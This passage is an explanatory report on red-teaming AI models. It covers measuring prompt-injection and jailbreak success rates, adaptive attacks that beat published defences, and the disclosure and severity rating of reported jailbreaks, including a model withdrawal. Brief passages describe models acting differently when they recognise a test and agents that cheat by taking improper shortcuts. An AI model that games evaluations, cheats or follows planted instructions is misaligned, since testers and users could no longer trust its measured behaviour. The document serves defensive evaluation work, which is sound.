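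There is also disagreement about publication. One interviewee thought that openness would improve red-teaming more than any other change, as long as it didn't increase harm. But Singh and colleagues warn that compulsory disclosure could encourage companies to set easy tests, and that details of an unfixed weakness can help attackers.

A company can answer part of the criticism by showing what it changed because of the tests, without publishing any attacks. Ofcom advises companies to keep the option of cancelling a launch, and experts told the regulator that some firms do not fix the problems they find because they are eager to release. If nobody in the company has the authority to delay the product, even an excellent red team cannot stop the problems it finds from reaching customers.

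## How are results measured, and when can they be trusted?

Red teams usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal under a stated test. A low rate may mean the defence is strong, but it can also result from weak attackers, a short test or a strict definition of success.

Suppose a theatre has a booking assistant that reads customers' emails. The theatre's testers send 200 hostile emails to a test copy to see whether any can get the assistant to issue a free ticket. One email succeeds, so the attack success rate is 0.5%.

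### What the percentage leaves out

The theatre's 0.5% depends partly on what its testers knew. A tester who has read the system prompt and can watch every tool call should succeed more often than a stranger who sees only the assistant's replies. Nasr and colleagues measured how much such knowledge helps against MELON, a defence that runs the model a second time on a dummy task and checks whether it takes the same actions. An attacking program succeeded 76% of the time with no information about MELON and 95% of the time with the full design.

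Results depend just as much on how success is defined. The assistant might promise a free ticket without issuing it, or issue one that the theatre's software then cancels. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) records three stages: whether the agent goes to the attacker's page, does anything there, and completes the harmful action, such as typing in login details. An attack that succeeds at the first stage can still fail at the last.

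Attack success rates also depend on what counts as an attempt. In Dziemian and colleagues' public competition, participants could try an attack, watch the agent's response, and submit only the promising attacks for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of submissions. The published rates use all attempts.

The model's settings and the length of the conversation can also change the result. Conley and Chang found that turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning lowered the success rate of multi-turn attacks by nearly 45 percentage points. Single-prompt attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7% of the time, while longer attacks succeeded 24.7% of the time. A buyer who saw only the single-prompt figure would think the model much safer than it is.

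### One attempt or many

Someone who wants a free ticket can send several emails, just as someone attempting a jailbreak can try repeatedly. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. When *p* is 0.5%, that chance is about 39% after 100 attempts and 92% after 500.

A test of Claude Opus 4.5 shows that real attempts are not independent. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for their developers, measured how often strong prompt injections succeeded after different numbers of attempts. The measured rates below come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

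| Attempts | Success rate if attempts were independent | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

The most likely reason for the gap is that some situations are much easier to exploit than others. Suppose only one in ten of the theatre's booking situations has a weakness, and each attempt on those has a 5% chance of success. The average success rate is still 0.5%. But after 500 attempts on every situation, the attacker will have broken about 10% of them, not 92%, because the rest have no weakness to exploit.

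Learning has the opposite effect. An attacker who studies each failure can improve the next attempt, and one who finds an email that works can send it again or share it. The first success may take 200 attempts and the second only one or two.

Varying an attack prompt works better than repeating it. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) estimated from a small experiment that ten varied attempts would succeed at least once 99.6% of the time, compared with 93.6% for ten copies of one prompt. The experiment used a tiny version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 that was very easy to attack, so the gap could be wider for a more resistant model.

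The formula is therefore only a rough guide, and it is better to measure success after several different numbers of attempts. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), a study of Google's Gemini and several open-weight models, reports the share of scenarios in which none of the first *k* adaptive attempts succeeded. A claim that all 150 attempts failed in 90% of scenarios is much harder to misread than a claim that a model resisted 90% of attacks, because it specifies how many attempts the attacker had.

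### When no attack succeeds

Suppose the theatre's testers send 300 hostile emails and get no tickets. If the true success rate were 1%, the chance of 300 failures would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The theatre can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, if all *n* attempts fail, the 95% upper limit on the success rate is roughly 3/*n*, so lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000 failed attempts.

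This calculation assumes that the trials are independent and that future attacks will resemble the ones in the test. Sending one email 300 times gives a good estimate of how often that email works, but shows very little about other emails. Heaton (2026), in *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, describes a commissioned test of Anthropic's Claude Code in which no attack succeeded in 72 scenarios run ten times each. A security researcher's targeted attack then worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample. The 720 failures put an upper limit on the likely success rate of the attacks in the test, but not on the success rate of the researcher's attack.

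### Replayed attacks and attackers who adapt

A static test replays a fixed list of known attacks, while an adaptive attacker revises each attack in response to the defence. The two approaches can give very different results. In October 2025 Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks on twelve published defences and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them, although the original papers had mostly reported attack success rates near zero.

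Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker. One program worked from the model's internal calculations, one was trained with reinforcement learning, and one searched through variations that a language model suggested. The fourth kind was human, with over 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes. They tested each defence only with the attackers they expected to do best. The table gives results for the automated attackers.

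| Kind of defence | Defences tested | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Over 95% against all three |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 96% against MetaSecAlign and 100% against the others |
| Separate detectors | Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% against PIGuard and at least 90% against the others |
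| Checks that rely on a secret | Data Sentinel, MELON | Bypassed Data Sentinel in every case; 95% against MELON |

The original papers used different tests, and Nasr and colleagues mostly reused those tests, so the rows can't be used to rank the defences. The human competitors also found hundreds of successful attacks, including 265 against Spotlighting and 69 against MELON.

The results for GPT-5 Mini show why static tests mislead. On the AgentDojo tasks, the ready-made attack never worked against it, even without any added defence, so a company could have added any product, run the static test and reported a perfect score. The search program gave very different results.

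| Defence added to GPT-5 Mini | Success of ready-made attack | Success of adaptive search | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75% | 72% |
| Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 76% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 49% | 54% |
| Model Armor | 0% | 56% | 61% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 0% | 69% | 75% |
| MELON | 0% | 71% | 66% |
| PromptGuard | 0% | 75% | 77% |

Spotlighting, which uses markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, seems to have helped here without disrupting ordinary work. But with Gemini 2.5 Pro it lowered the search program's success rate only from 100% to 99%. Results also varied a lot between runs of the search, so small differences in the table may be due to chance. The last column matters because a detector can lower the attack success rate by blocking legitimate work, as PIGuard did.

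Passing a static test doesn't show that a system is strong, because known attacks go out of date. Developers train models on them, and the people who design a defence have usually seen them too. A real attacker has no reason to stay within a published list. Static tests are still an easy way to check that an old attack hasn't started working again after an update, and a system that fails one is clearly weak.

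Nasr and colleagues did not test CaMeL or other designs that fix the agent's plan in advance, because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. Their results are strong evidence that prompts, training and detectors do not give complete protection, but they provide little evidence about limits that ordinary software enforces.

### Did the attackers have too much to spend?

One objection to the study by Nasr and colleagues is that it gave attackers plenty of computing power. The researchers say they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. The search program could also see how suspicious a detector had rated each attempt, which an outside attacker usually can't. Someone who only wanted a free theatre ticket wouldn't train an attacking model to get it, and a real service might close the account after the first dozen failures.

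The search itself was fairly small, though, with a limit of 800 queries per scenario. Where it succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success was between 13 and 110, depending on the model and defence. Those medians leave out every scenario in which the search failed. Against GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting, the median was 73.5 queries, but the search succeeded in only 47% of scenarios, so the median would be over 800 if the failures were included.

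Zhang and colleagues provide better evidence against the objection. They allowed their adaptive attacker only ten rounds per page, and it knew how each defence worked but couldn't see inside the models. Across 21 combinations of agent and defence, it got the agent to complete the harmful action about 92% of the time on average. This shows that an adaptive attack doesn't need a large budget, though the result may not carry over to other products because the defences were for agents that browse the web.

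In the 29 scenarios that both people and the search program attempted, the program succeeded in 69%. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, but that counts hundreds of people as one attacker. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two scored lower than the program. In the competition's published comparisons, the share of submissions that succeeded ranged from 0% to 44%, depending on the model and defence.

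Those rates per submission are also a poor way to compare defences. Against Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% of submissions succeeded with Spotlighting and 28.8% without it. Spotlighting may have made the model more vulnerable to attack, but the difference could also arise because participants varied in skill and chose how much effort to put into each challenge.

The objection is fair for attackers with little to gain. A defence that raises the number of attempts from 13 to 80 may be enough to protect theatre tickets, but not a company's payroll. Nasr and colleagues show that a determined attacker can beat these defences, but not how many casual attackers would give up first.

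### Attempts, hours and money

Some evaluators measure the effort needed for a first successful attack, as FAR.AI did in dollars and the UK AI Security Institute did in expert hours. This is often more useful to a company than a success rate because the company can compare the effort with what an attacker would gain. For example, a theatre can tolerate an attack that costs the attacker £500 per ticket if the tickets are worth much less than that.

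Measuring how long a jailbreak takes can also show differences between models that all eventually fail. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), chief executive Matt Fredrikson recalls the company's first competition, in September 2024. Participants often jailbroke Chinese open-weight models within minutes, but models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours. Skilled participants could usually jailbreak those too within about a day.

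Effort is hard to compare between people and programs. A program may send 500 prompts in the time a person takes to write one, so it can need more attempts and still finish sooner. The hours an attack takes also depend on the attacker's skill and on whether someone has already published a working method. If nobody succeeds, there is no time to first success, so testers should report the time spent, such as "no free ticket in 40 expert hours".

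### The competition published in March 2026

The largest published test of indirect prompt injection with human attackers is the competition that Dziemian and colleagues described in March 2026. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In most scenarios, an attack had to pass two checks. Ordinary software checked whether the agent had taken a specified harmful action, such as calling a particular tool. A language model then read the agent's visible reply and scored it from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, and every score had to be above 7. One criterion was always whether the reply hid the attack from the user. Seven scenarios used only the software check, and two used only the language model.

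The concealment requirement lowered the published rates considerably. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and its reply passed the second check in about 53% of those cases, which gives the published 8.5%. For a company that would suffer the harm whether or not the user noticed, the 16% is more relevant. Without the concealment requirement, the rate for Claude Opus 4.5 is about 2% instead of 0.5%.

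Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on how vulnerable the agents are to single-turn attacks. Participants could read the conversation before the planted text, knew exactly which action they had to cause, and could see which tools the agent had used. A real attacker would have to find out or guess all this. The organisers also had the providers' extra filters switched off, and most of the models ran without the step-by-step reasoning that may help them resist.

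The competition's conditions justify calling the measured rates an "upper bound" more than the skill of its attackers does. The rates are averages over people of very different ability, and a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. A skilled attacker could do better than the average, even with less information. The competition also excluded attacks that develop over several turns.

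Counting scenarios instead of attempts makes the strongest model look much weaker. Participants broke Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35% (the organisers left four opening-round scenarios out of the final results). It faced about 12,000 attempts, or roughly 324 per scenario if spread evenly. If every attempt had the same independent 0.5% chance of success, participants would have broken it in about 30 scenarios. They did so in fewer than half that many, which is further evidence that weaknesses cluster in particular situations.

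The organisers later replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. Of the attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL, none worked on Claude Opus 4.5, but attacks that had beaten Opus worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models. A fixed list of attacks collected from weak models can therefore make a strong model look almost invulnerable. Many attacks failed even when replayed on the model they had beaten. The competition had run each attack only once, so some of its successes and failures were luck.

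The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which helped analyse the data, argues in *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* that security tests have to keep changing because attackers do. Gray Swan has kept running the competition. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection AI, lists further rounds in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. In October, Gray Swan opened its largest competition yet, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, up from $40,000 for the competition whose results were published in March.

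Success rates from different rounds can be hard to compare, because the models, scenarios and attackers all change. Fredrikson told Kahn that attacking agents takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot did, so fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. A lower success rate in a later round may mean that the models improved or that the best attackers stayed away.

### When the judge is wrong

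In large tests, a language model often judges whether each attempt succeeded. When successes are rare, its false alarms can outnumber them, as a safety classifier's can when abuse is rare. Suppose the theatre's testers make 10,000 attempts, and 50 produce a free ticket. A judge that recognises 90% of successes and wrongly counts 1% of failures as successes would report 45 real successes and about 100 false ones. The measured success rate would be 1.4%, nearly three times the true rate of 0.5%.

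The testers can correct for this by marking a sample by hand to estimate how often the judge errs. If *m* is the measured rate, *s* the share of real successes the judge recognises and *f* the share of failures it wrongly counts as successes, the true rate is (*m* − *f*)/(*s* − *f*). But when successes are rare, a small error in *f* can change the result a lot. If the testers estimated *f* as 1.2% instead of 1%, their answer would fall from 0.5% to 0.3%. It would be safer for a person to read all 145 or so reported successes, plus a sample of the reported failures to see what the judge had missed.

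An attacking program can also learn to exploit flaws in the judge instead of beating the defence. One of the programs Nasr and colleagues used raised its score in a way that gave no meaningful evidence about the defence, so they checked all their successful attacks by hand. In their competition for human attackers, automatic checks that used no language model sometimes failed too, and people had to rule on appeals.

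Grading errors can also make a system look safer than it is. FAR.AI's grader, for example, missed about a quarter of successful jailbreaks. Concealment is especially hard to judge because it depends on what a user would notice. Dziemian and colleagues based their pass mark of 7 on experience with earlier competitions and did not test it on data from the competition they studied. *Will the User Ever Know?* (2026), which measures how often an injection succeeds without leaving a visible trace, also uses a language model as judge. People who checked the model's decisions mostly agreed with them, but they didn't check decisions for every defence in the study.

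When the harm is an action, a test can avoid most of these problems by checking records. The theatre can look in its booking system to see whether the assistant issued a free ticket, so it doesn't need a language model to decide. It would still need a judge for questions such as whether a reply was insulting.

### When the model recognises the test

A test copy of the theatre's assistant might have customers with names like Test User 14, performances on dates that don't exist, and an inbox in which nearly every email is hostile. A model that detects these signs may be more careful than it would be with real customers, which would make the measured attack success rate too low. The rate could instead be too high if the model responds as if the situation were a game and does something it would otherwise refuse.

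The theatre could run the same attacks twice, once with obviously invented data and once with real correspondence in which the personal details have been changed. A large difference in the results would suggest that the model's behaviour depends on how realistic the test looks. The testers can also search the model's written reasoning for remarks that the test seems artificial. The absence of such remarks is only weak evidence that the model treated the test as real, because a model can take something into account without writing it down.

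Realism may affect results. In the March competition, attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time in coding scenarios, which the organisers built from records of real coding sessions, and 4.8% of the time in scenarios with other tools, where a language model sometimes invented the tools' output. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that the coding scenarios looked more like the models' safety training. The tasks also differed, so realism may not be the cause.

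A model may also do well because it has seen the test before. If the test's attacks and correct responses get into the model's training data, the model can learn them without becoming any better at resisting new attacks. Keeping the test secret prevents this, but then outsiders can't check whether the test is any good.

### Gray Swan's tracker

Gray Swan keeps the test items in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* secret for this reason. The tracker, launched on 1 December 2026, is one of the most current public sources on how models compare, with 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. Two of the benchmarks measure how often a single jailbreak attempt gets a model to help with chemical or biological weapons. Against GPT-6.2 Astra, 1.4% of chemical and 2.9% of biological attempts succeeded, compared with 5.7% and 6.2% against Gemini 4 Neon.

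These rates are for a single attempt. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made ten would succeed at least once about 13% of the time at a rate of 1.4%, and about 44% of the time at 5.7%. The real figures are probably lower for attackers who keep hitting the same obstacles and higher for those who learn from failed attempts.

The tracker also covers Gray Swan's public competitions. In one that ran from 16 to 27 November 2026, success rates for 24 models ranged from 0.3% to 11.4% per attempt. The range published in March was 0.5% to 8.5%, but the models and attackers had changed, so comparing the two doesn't show whether defences have improved. A summary on the front page counts each message from a participant as an attempt, so a jailbreak that takes six messages adds six attempts and one success. It also lists 4,508 red-teamers, of whom only 1,179 broke a model, which is another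 reason not to treat an average rate as the rate a skilled attacker would achieve.

Gray Swan publishes a policy on its independence, but it has commercial ties to companies it ranks. It helps Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind test models before release, and developers pay for some of its prizes. These ties don't make the results wrong, but the results are harder for others to check because some test items are secret.

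Readers also need to check which benchmark a figure comes from. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported at the launch that GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of tests and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Those tests measured whether agents take improper shortcuts in ordinary work, with nobody attacking them. The theatre would learn more from the tracker's separate benchmark for indirect prompt injection, but would still have to test the assistant with its own prompt, filters and booking tools.

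## What happens after a weakness is found?

Once someone reports a weakness, the company has to reproduce it, judge how serious it is, limit the harm, fix the product, check that the fix lasts and tell the people affected. Software companies have followed these steps for decades. With language models, the fix is less certain, and people disagree more about which weaknesses are serious.

Suppose an online card shop has an assistant that writes verses and posts the printed cards to addresses in a customer's account. Its rules forbid verses that mock a named person. A customer reports that a certain way of asking gets the assistant to write such a verse almost every time.

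### Confirming the report and limiting the harm

The shop's staff repeat the request on the same version of the assistant, with the same system prompt and settings. A single refusal is weak evidence, because a model's replies vary. If the trick works 10% of the time, ten attempts will all fail about 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). It takes about 30 attempts to bring that chance below 5%.

They then change the name, the occasion and the wording to see how far the weakness extends. They also search the logs for earlier uses of it to find out whether any insulting cards have already gone out.

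Until the repair is ready, the shop needs a temporary measure, which will probably be cruder. It could stop the assistant from using names at all, but that would ruin a business that mostly sells birthday cards. Staff could instead read each card before posting it, which would be slower but would keep the shop open.

Temporary measures have to cover everything the attack could have reached, including exposed credentials. Cline, for example, removed its vulnerable bot but left an exposed credential working.

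### Why a repair is rarely final

A programmer can often fix a flaw in ordinary software by changing particular lines of code, and a correct patch removes the flaw for every input. A model's tendency to refuse is spread across its weights, so there are no such lines to change. Retraining is slow and can alter the model's behaviour elsewhere, so a company that needs a quick repair usually adds a safety classifier or removes one of the model's permissions.

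A classifier suits cases where the harm is in the text. The shop could train one on the reported verses and many variations of them. It would catch most verses that resemble those examples, but a customer might find a subtler kind of insult that it misses. It would also block some affectionate teasing, which many people want in a birthday card.

Withdrawing a permission suits attacks that make the assistant take an action. Suppose a note in a customer's address book contains a planted instruction to send a card to everyone listed. The shop could make its software ask the customer to confirm each recipient. This would work however the attacker worded the instruction, provided customers read what they were confirming. But the model would still be just as likely to follow planted text, so an attacker could have it put an advert in a card's verse instead. A product manager who wants fewer clicks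 could also undo the protection later by restoring the permission without knowing why it was removed.

People disagree about how hard jailbreaks are to fix. Google has argued that they need long-term work across several disciplines, which is one reason it doesn't want a disclosure programme for them. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) reply that some methods can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Gleave runs FAR.AI, and Barton-Cooper has reported jailbreaks to developers. Both positions can be partly right, since blocking one class quickly doesn't prevent people from finding another.

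The shop should therefore keep every successful attack and rerun it whenever the model, system prompt, filters or tools change, which software developers call regression testing. This matters because old attacks can work on new models. Struppek and colleagues found that a public jailbreak for DeepSeek's previous model still worked on V4-Pro. The tests should include variations on each attack, several attempts at each, and a set of harmless jokes that the assistant should write.

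### The withdrawal of Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, one of the most capable models went offline for everyone because of a single reported bypass. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Only a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity, could use Mythos 5. In the month before the launch, Anthropic had doubled the staff working on cybersecurity safeguards.

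Researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. The US government learned of their report, and on Friday 12 June the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from using either model. Ma (2026) reported in *‘It’s not a jailbreak’* that the ban included Anthropic's own employees who were not US citizens. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

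The government didn't publish the order or its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* judged that the most likely legal basis was a 2018 export control law. Under that law, the Commerce Department can privately tell a company by letter that it needs a licence. The department had often used such letters to restrict chip exports to China, but had never issued one as broad as this.

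Over the next two and a half weeks, Anthropic reviewed the findings with the government and Amazon and trained the new classifier to block the reported technique. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. Bove (2026) called the outcome "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

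The withdrawal affected far more uses than the weakness did. People who used Fable 5 to draft letters lost access because of a report about software vulnerabilities. Anthropic could have blocked every cybersecurity request while it investigated, but that would not have satisfied an order that covered the models themselves.

### How serious was the bypass?

In its first statement, Anthropic called the weakness a "potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak", according to ITPro's *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems "for all users"*. The company argued that withdrawing models over such weaknesses would essentially stop all developers from releasing new models.

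Anthropic's later tests support the claim that the bypass was minor. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, all less capable than Fable 5, could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tested, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of an exploit. This is good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, but weaker evidence about what other outputs the technique might have produced. Anthropic also had a strong interest in finding that the bypass was minor.

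The government's actions are the main evidence of its view. It treated the bypass as a threat to national security, then lifted the order once Anthropic had added a classifier and promised closer cooperation. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Commerce Department's CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That verdict is surprising, since the old safeguards' failure had just led the department to restrict the model, but strong safeguards can still have a gap.

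Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security, read the Amazon findings after Anthropic showed them to her. "It's not a jailbreak," she wrote, arguing that the prompts produced information that defenders need. Part of this disagreement is about what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic had deliberately set its classifiers to block some probably harmless requests, and the technique got an answer to one of them. If a jailbreak is any way of getting help that the developer meant the model to refuse, the technique was one, even if the answer was useful to defenders and did no harm.

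Other observers worried about the precedent. Just Security saw no clear reason why the government had singled out Anthropic, and noted speculation about an existing dispute with the Pentagon. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned in posts on X quoted by Ma that developers might become less willing to discuss possible weaknesses with the government. If so, the order could leave officials knowing less about future bypasses.

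### Anthropic's severity scale

The dispute was hard to settle partly because the industry had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak. In early July, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other companies are helping to develop (Mitchell, 2026, *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*). The scale has five levels, CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical), based on scores for four factors.

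| What the scale measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Ordinary tools or weaker models can do the same | It greatly speeds up even experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth: how many targets or kinds of attack it works for | One vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation: how little work turns it into a real attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
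| Discoverability: how easily an attacker could obtain it | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

Capability gain and ease of weaponisation involve different skills. A jailbreak might give an expert hacker valuable help but be very hard to use without experience of prompting models. Such a jailbreak would score high for capability gain and low for ease of weaponisation.

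The four scores add up to a provisional level. Reviewers can raise that level but can't lower it. They might raise it if a narrow jailbreak exposes a critical flaw in very common software, if no repair is likely soon, or if attackers could combine the weakness with another known one.

Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. If the factor were four, a CJS-4 jailbreak would be 64 times as serious as a CJS-1. A company that reported only its average level could therefore hide one very serious jailbreak among many trivial ones.

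Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a vulnerability in a widely used piece of logging software that became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have received a higher rating because it would have given an attacker something new and dangerous. A jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell today produces the same output, but every vulnerability scanner already detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero. Under the draft's rules, a jailbreak with zero capability gain is rated CJS-0, however easy it is to use.

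Under the same rule, the Amazon finding would probably score CJS-0, if weaker models really could do everything in the report. Anthropic wrote the rule shortly after the government had withdrawn its model over that finding, so it would be better for someone else to do the scoring. But the rule is reasonable, because blocking one model achieves little when an attacker can get the same help from another.

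A rating can therefore become too high or too low over time. Capability gain falls as ordinary tools improve, while discoverability can go from zero to the maximum in an afternoon if someone posts the technique online. Companies need to record when they scored a jailbreak and score it again when circumstances change.

### Other ways of rating jailbreaks

The obvious model for such scales is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, or CVSS, which security teams use to rate flaws in ordinary software. Its scores reflect how an attacker reaches the flaw, how difficult the attack is and what damage it could do. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* asks what two decades of such scoring can teach people who rate jailbreaks. One difficulty is that CVSS was built around technical damage, such as stolen data or a service that stops working, whereas a jailbreak can produce dangerous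 advice while every computer involved works normally.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum proposed a CVSS-style rating system for jailbreaks. It grades them by capability gain, scope and how easy they are to deploy (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*). These criteria closely resemble three of Anthropic's, but the proposal comes from an industry body whose members also include OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Anthropic's competitors are more likely to adopt a scale from their own trade body than one from Anthropic.

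Another scheme, 0din.ai's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, also counts how many models a jailbreak affects (its "blast radius"), which matters a lot to anyone deciding whom to warn. Anthropic's breadth score counts tasks and targets, so a jailbreak that worked on one company's model could get the same score as one that worked on ten companies' models.

### Do the scales suit harassment and sexual images?

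Anthropic's scale covers cybersecurity, and it would give misleading results for many of the harms trust and safety teams handle. Suppose an image tool has a weakness that lets users make sexual pictures of real people. Other apps can already do this, so the capability gain is zero and the weakness rates CJS-0. But the woman in the picture is harmed just as much as she would be if no other app could make it. Scales that give weight to capability gain, including the Forum's, will tend to underrate such cases.

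The card shop has the same problem. Anyone can write a cruel verse without help, but here the shop wrote it, printed it and delivered it to the victim's home.

Ease of use and discoverability still matter, because a trick that anyone can copy from social media will hurt more people. A trust and safety team could combine them with questions about the victims: how badly the content could hurt someone, how many people it could reach, whether children are involved and whether anyone can undo the harm. It could also borrow Anthropic's rule that a score can rise but not fall. The worst plausible harm to one person would set the minimum level, and the number of people affected could raise it. A sexual image of a child would then get the highest rating even if only one user had found the weakness and many other tools shared it.

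### Bug bounties and confidentiality

A bug bounty pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses. Barton-Cooper and Gleave wrote in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a specific way to report jailbreaks. Both run bounty programmes for jailbreaks that get a model to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Researchers have to apply, sign a confidentiality agreement and let the company judge their work by criteria they can't see. They also need the company's consent to publish, and Anthropic's rule applies even to jailbreaks it has already fixed.

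After the Fable 5 withdrawal, Anthropic opened a separate programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of that model. It doesn't pay for reports, but anyone can submit one without signing a confidentiality agreement. Researchers can publish once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic, and can report the same jailbreak to other companies.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave believe outside pressure explains why this programme is more open than the one for weapons. That seems likely, given when Anthropic created it. Secrecy is also easier to justify for weapons, because instructions for making one remain dangerous after the company has fixed the jailbreak that produced them. But this justifies keeping only the prompts and answers secret. A researcher could still say that a jailbreak existed and how long the company took to fix it, which is roughly what Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose.

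Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws, which cover problems such as stolen company data and access to other people's accounts. A researcher may therefore find it easier to report a prompt injection that leaks another user's email than a jailbreak that gets a chatbot to write something forbidden.

Google instead relies on feedback buttons in its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons, but had no way to describe a technique and got no confirmation that anyone had received the report. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced extremely dangerous answers, and got only an automated reply.

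Poor reporting arrangements can lead people to sell a jailbreak or publish it before anyone has fixed it. Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, questions why anyone would sign a confidentiality agreement just to tell a company what is wrong with its product. Still, companies need some secrecy while they fix the problem. The older practice in software security was to agree on a delay of a few months before the researcher could publish.

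Barton-Cooper and Gleave also want developers to publish their grading criteria and let an independent expert hear appeals. They argue that developers have a reason to rate jailbreaks as minor, because developers like to advertise how well their models withstand testing. Gleave's organisation also has an interest in outside testing, since it does this work for developers, but that doesn't make the proposal less sensible.

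A small company like the card shop can do without a paid programme, but it needs an address that somebody checks, a promise to reply, and a clear statement of when someone who reports a weakness may publish it. It also needs a way to contact the company that supplies its model, since the weakness may affect every other product built on that model.

### Weaknesses that affect several companies

A jailbreak that works on one developer's model often works on others. The bounty programmes' confidentiality agreements leave it unclear whether a researcher who has reported a jailbreak to one developer may warn the rest.

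Developers can also warn each other. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* describes an agreement its members signed in March 2025 to share information about threats, dangerous capabilities and weaknesses, including jailbreaks. The Forum's *Progress Update* reported in February 2026 that members had shared collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. This helps the largest developers, but a company outside the Forum, or a shop that uses a member's model, may not hear about a weakness.

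Software security has a more open system, called coordinated disclosure. The researcher tells the affected companies about the flaw in private, and they agree on a date for making the details public that gives the companies time to fix it. Since 1988 the CERT Coordination Center, part of the Software Engineering Institute in the United States, has acted as a go-between for flaws that affect several companies.

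Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed something similar for AI in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), with a standard form for reporting flaws, company programmes that accept many kinds of flaw and protect researchers legally, and a shared system for sending each report to everyone it might affect. The form would help staff reproduce the problem, which is their first job after a report arrives and which they can't do without knowing which version of the product had it.

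Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent organisation to check who is submitting reports, grade the reports consistently, notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and pay researchers from a fund supported by the developers. It would also publish how many jailbreaks each model had and how long they took to fix. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and other universities took a first step towards this by releasing an open-source tool called FLARE-AI. It sends reports to the CERT Coordination Center, but developers can still choose not to respond.

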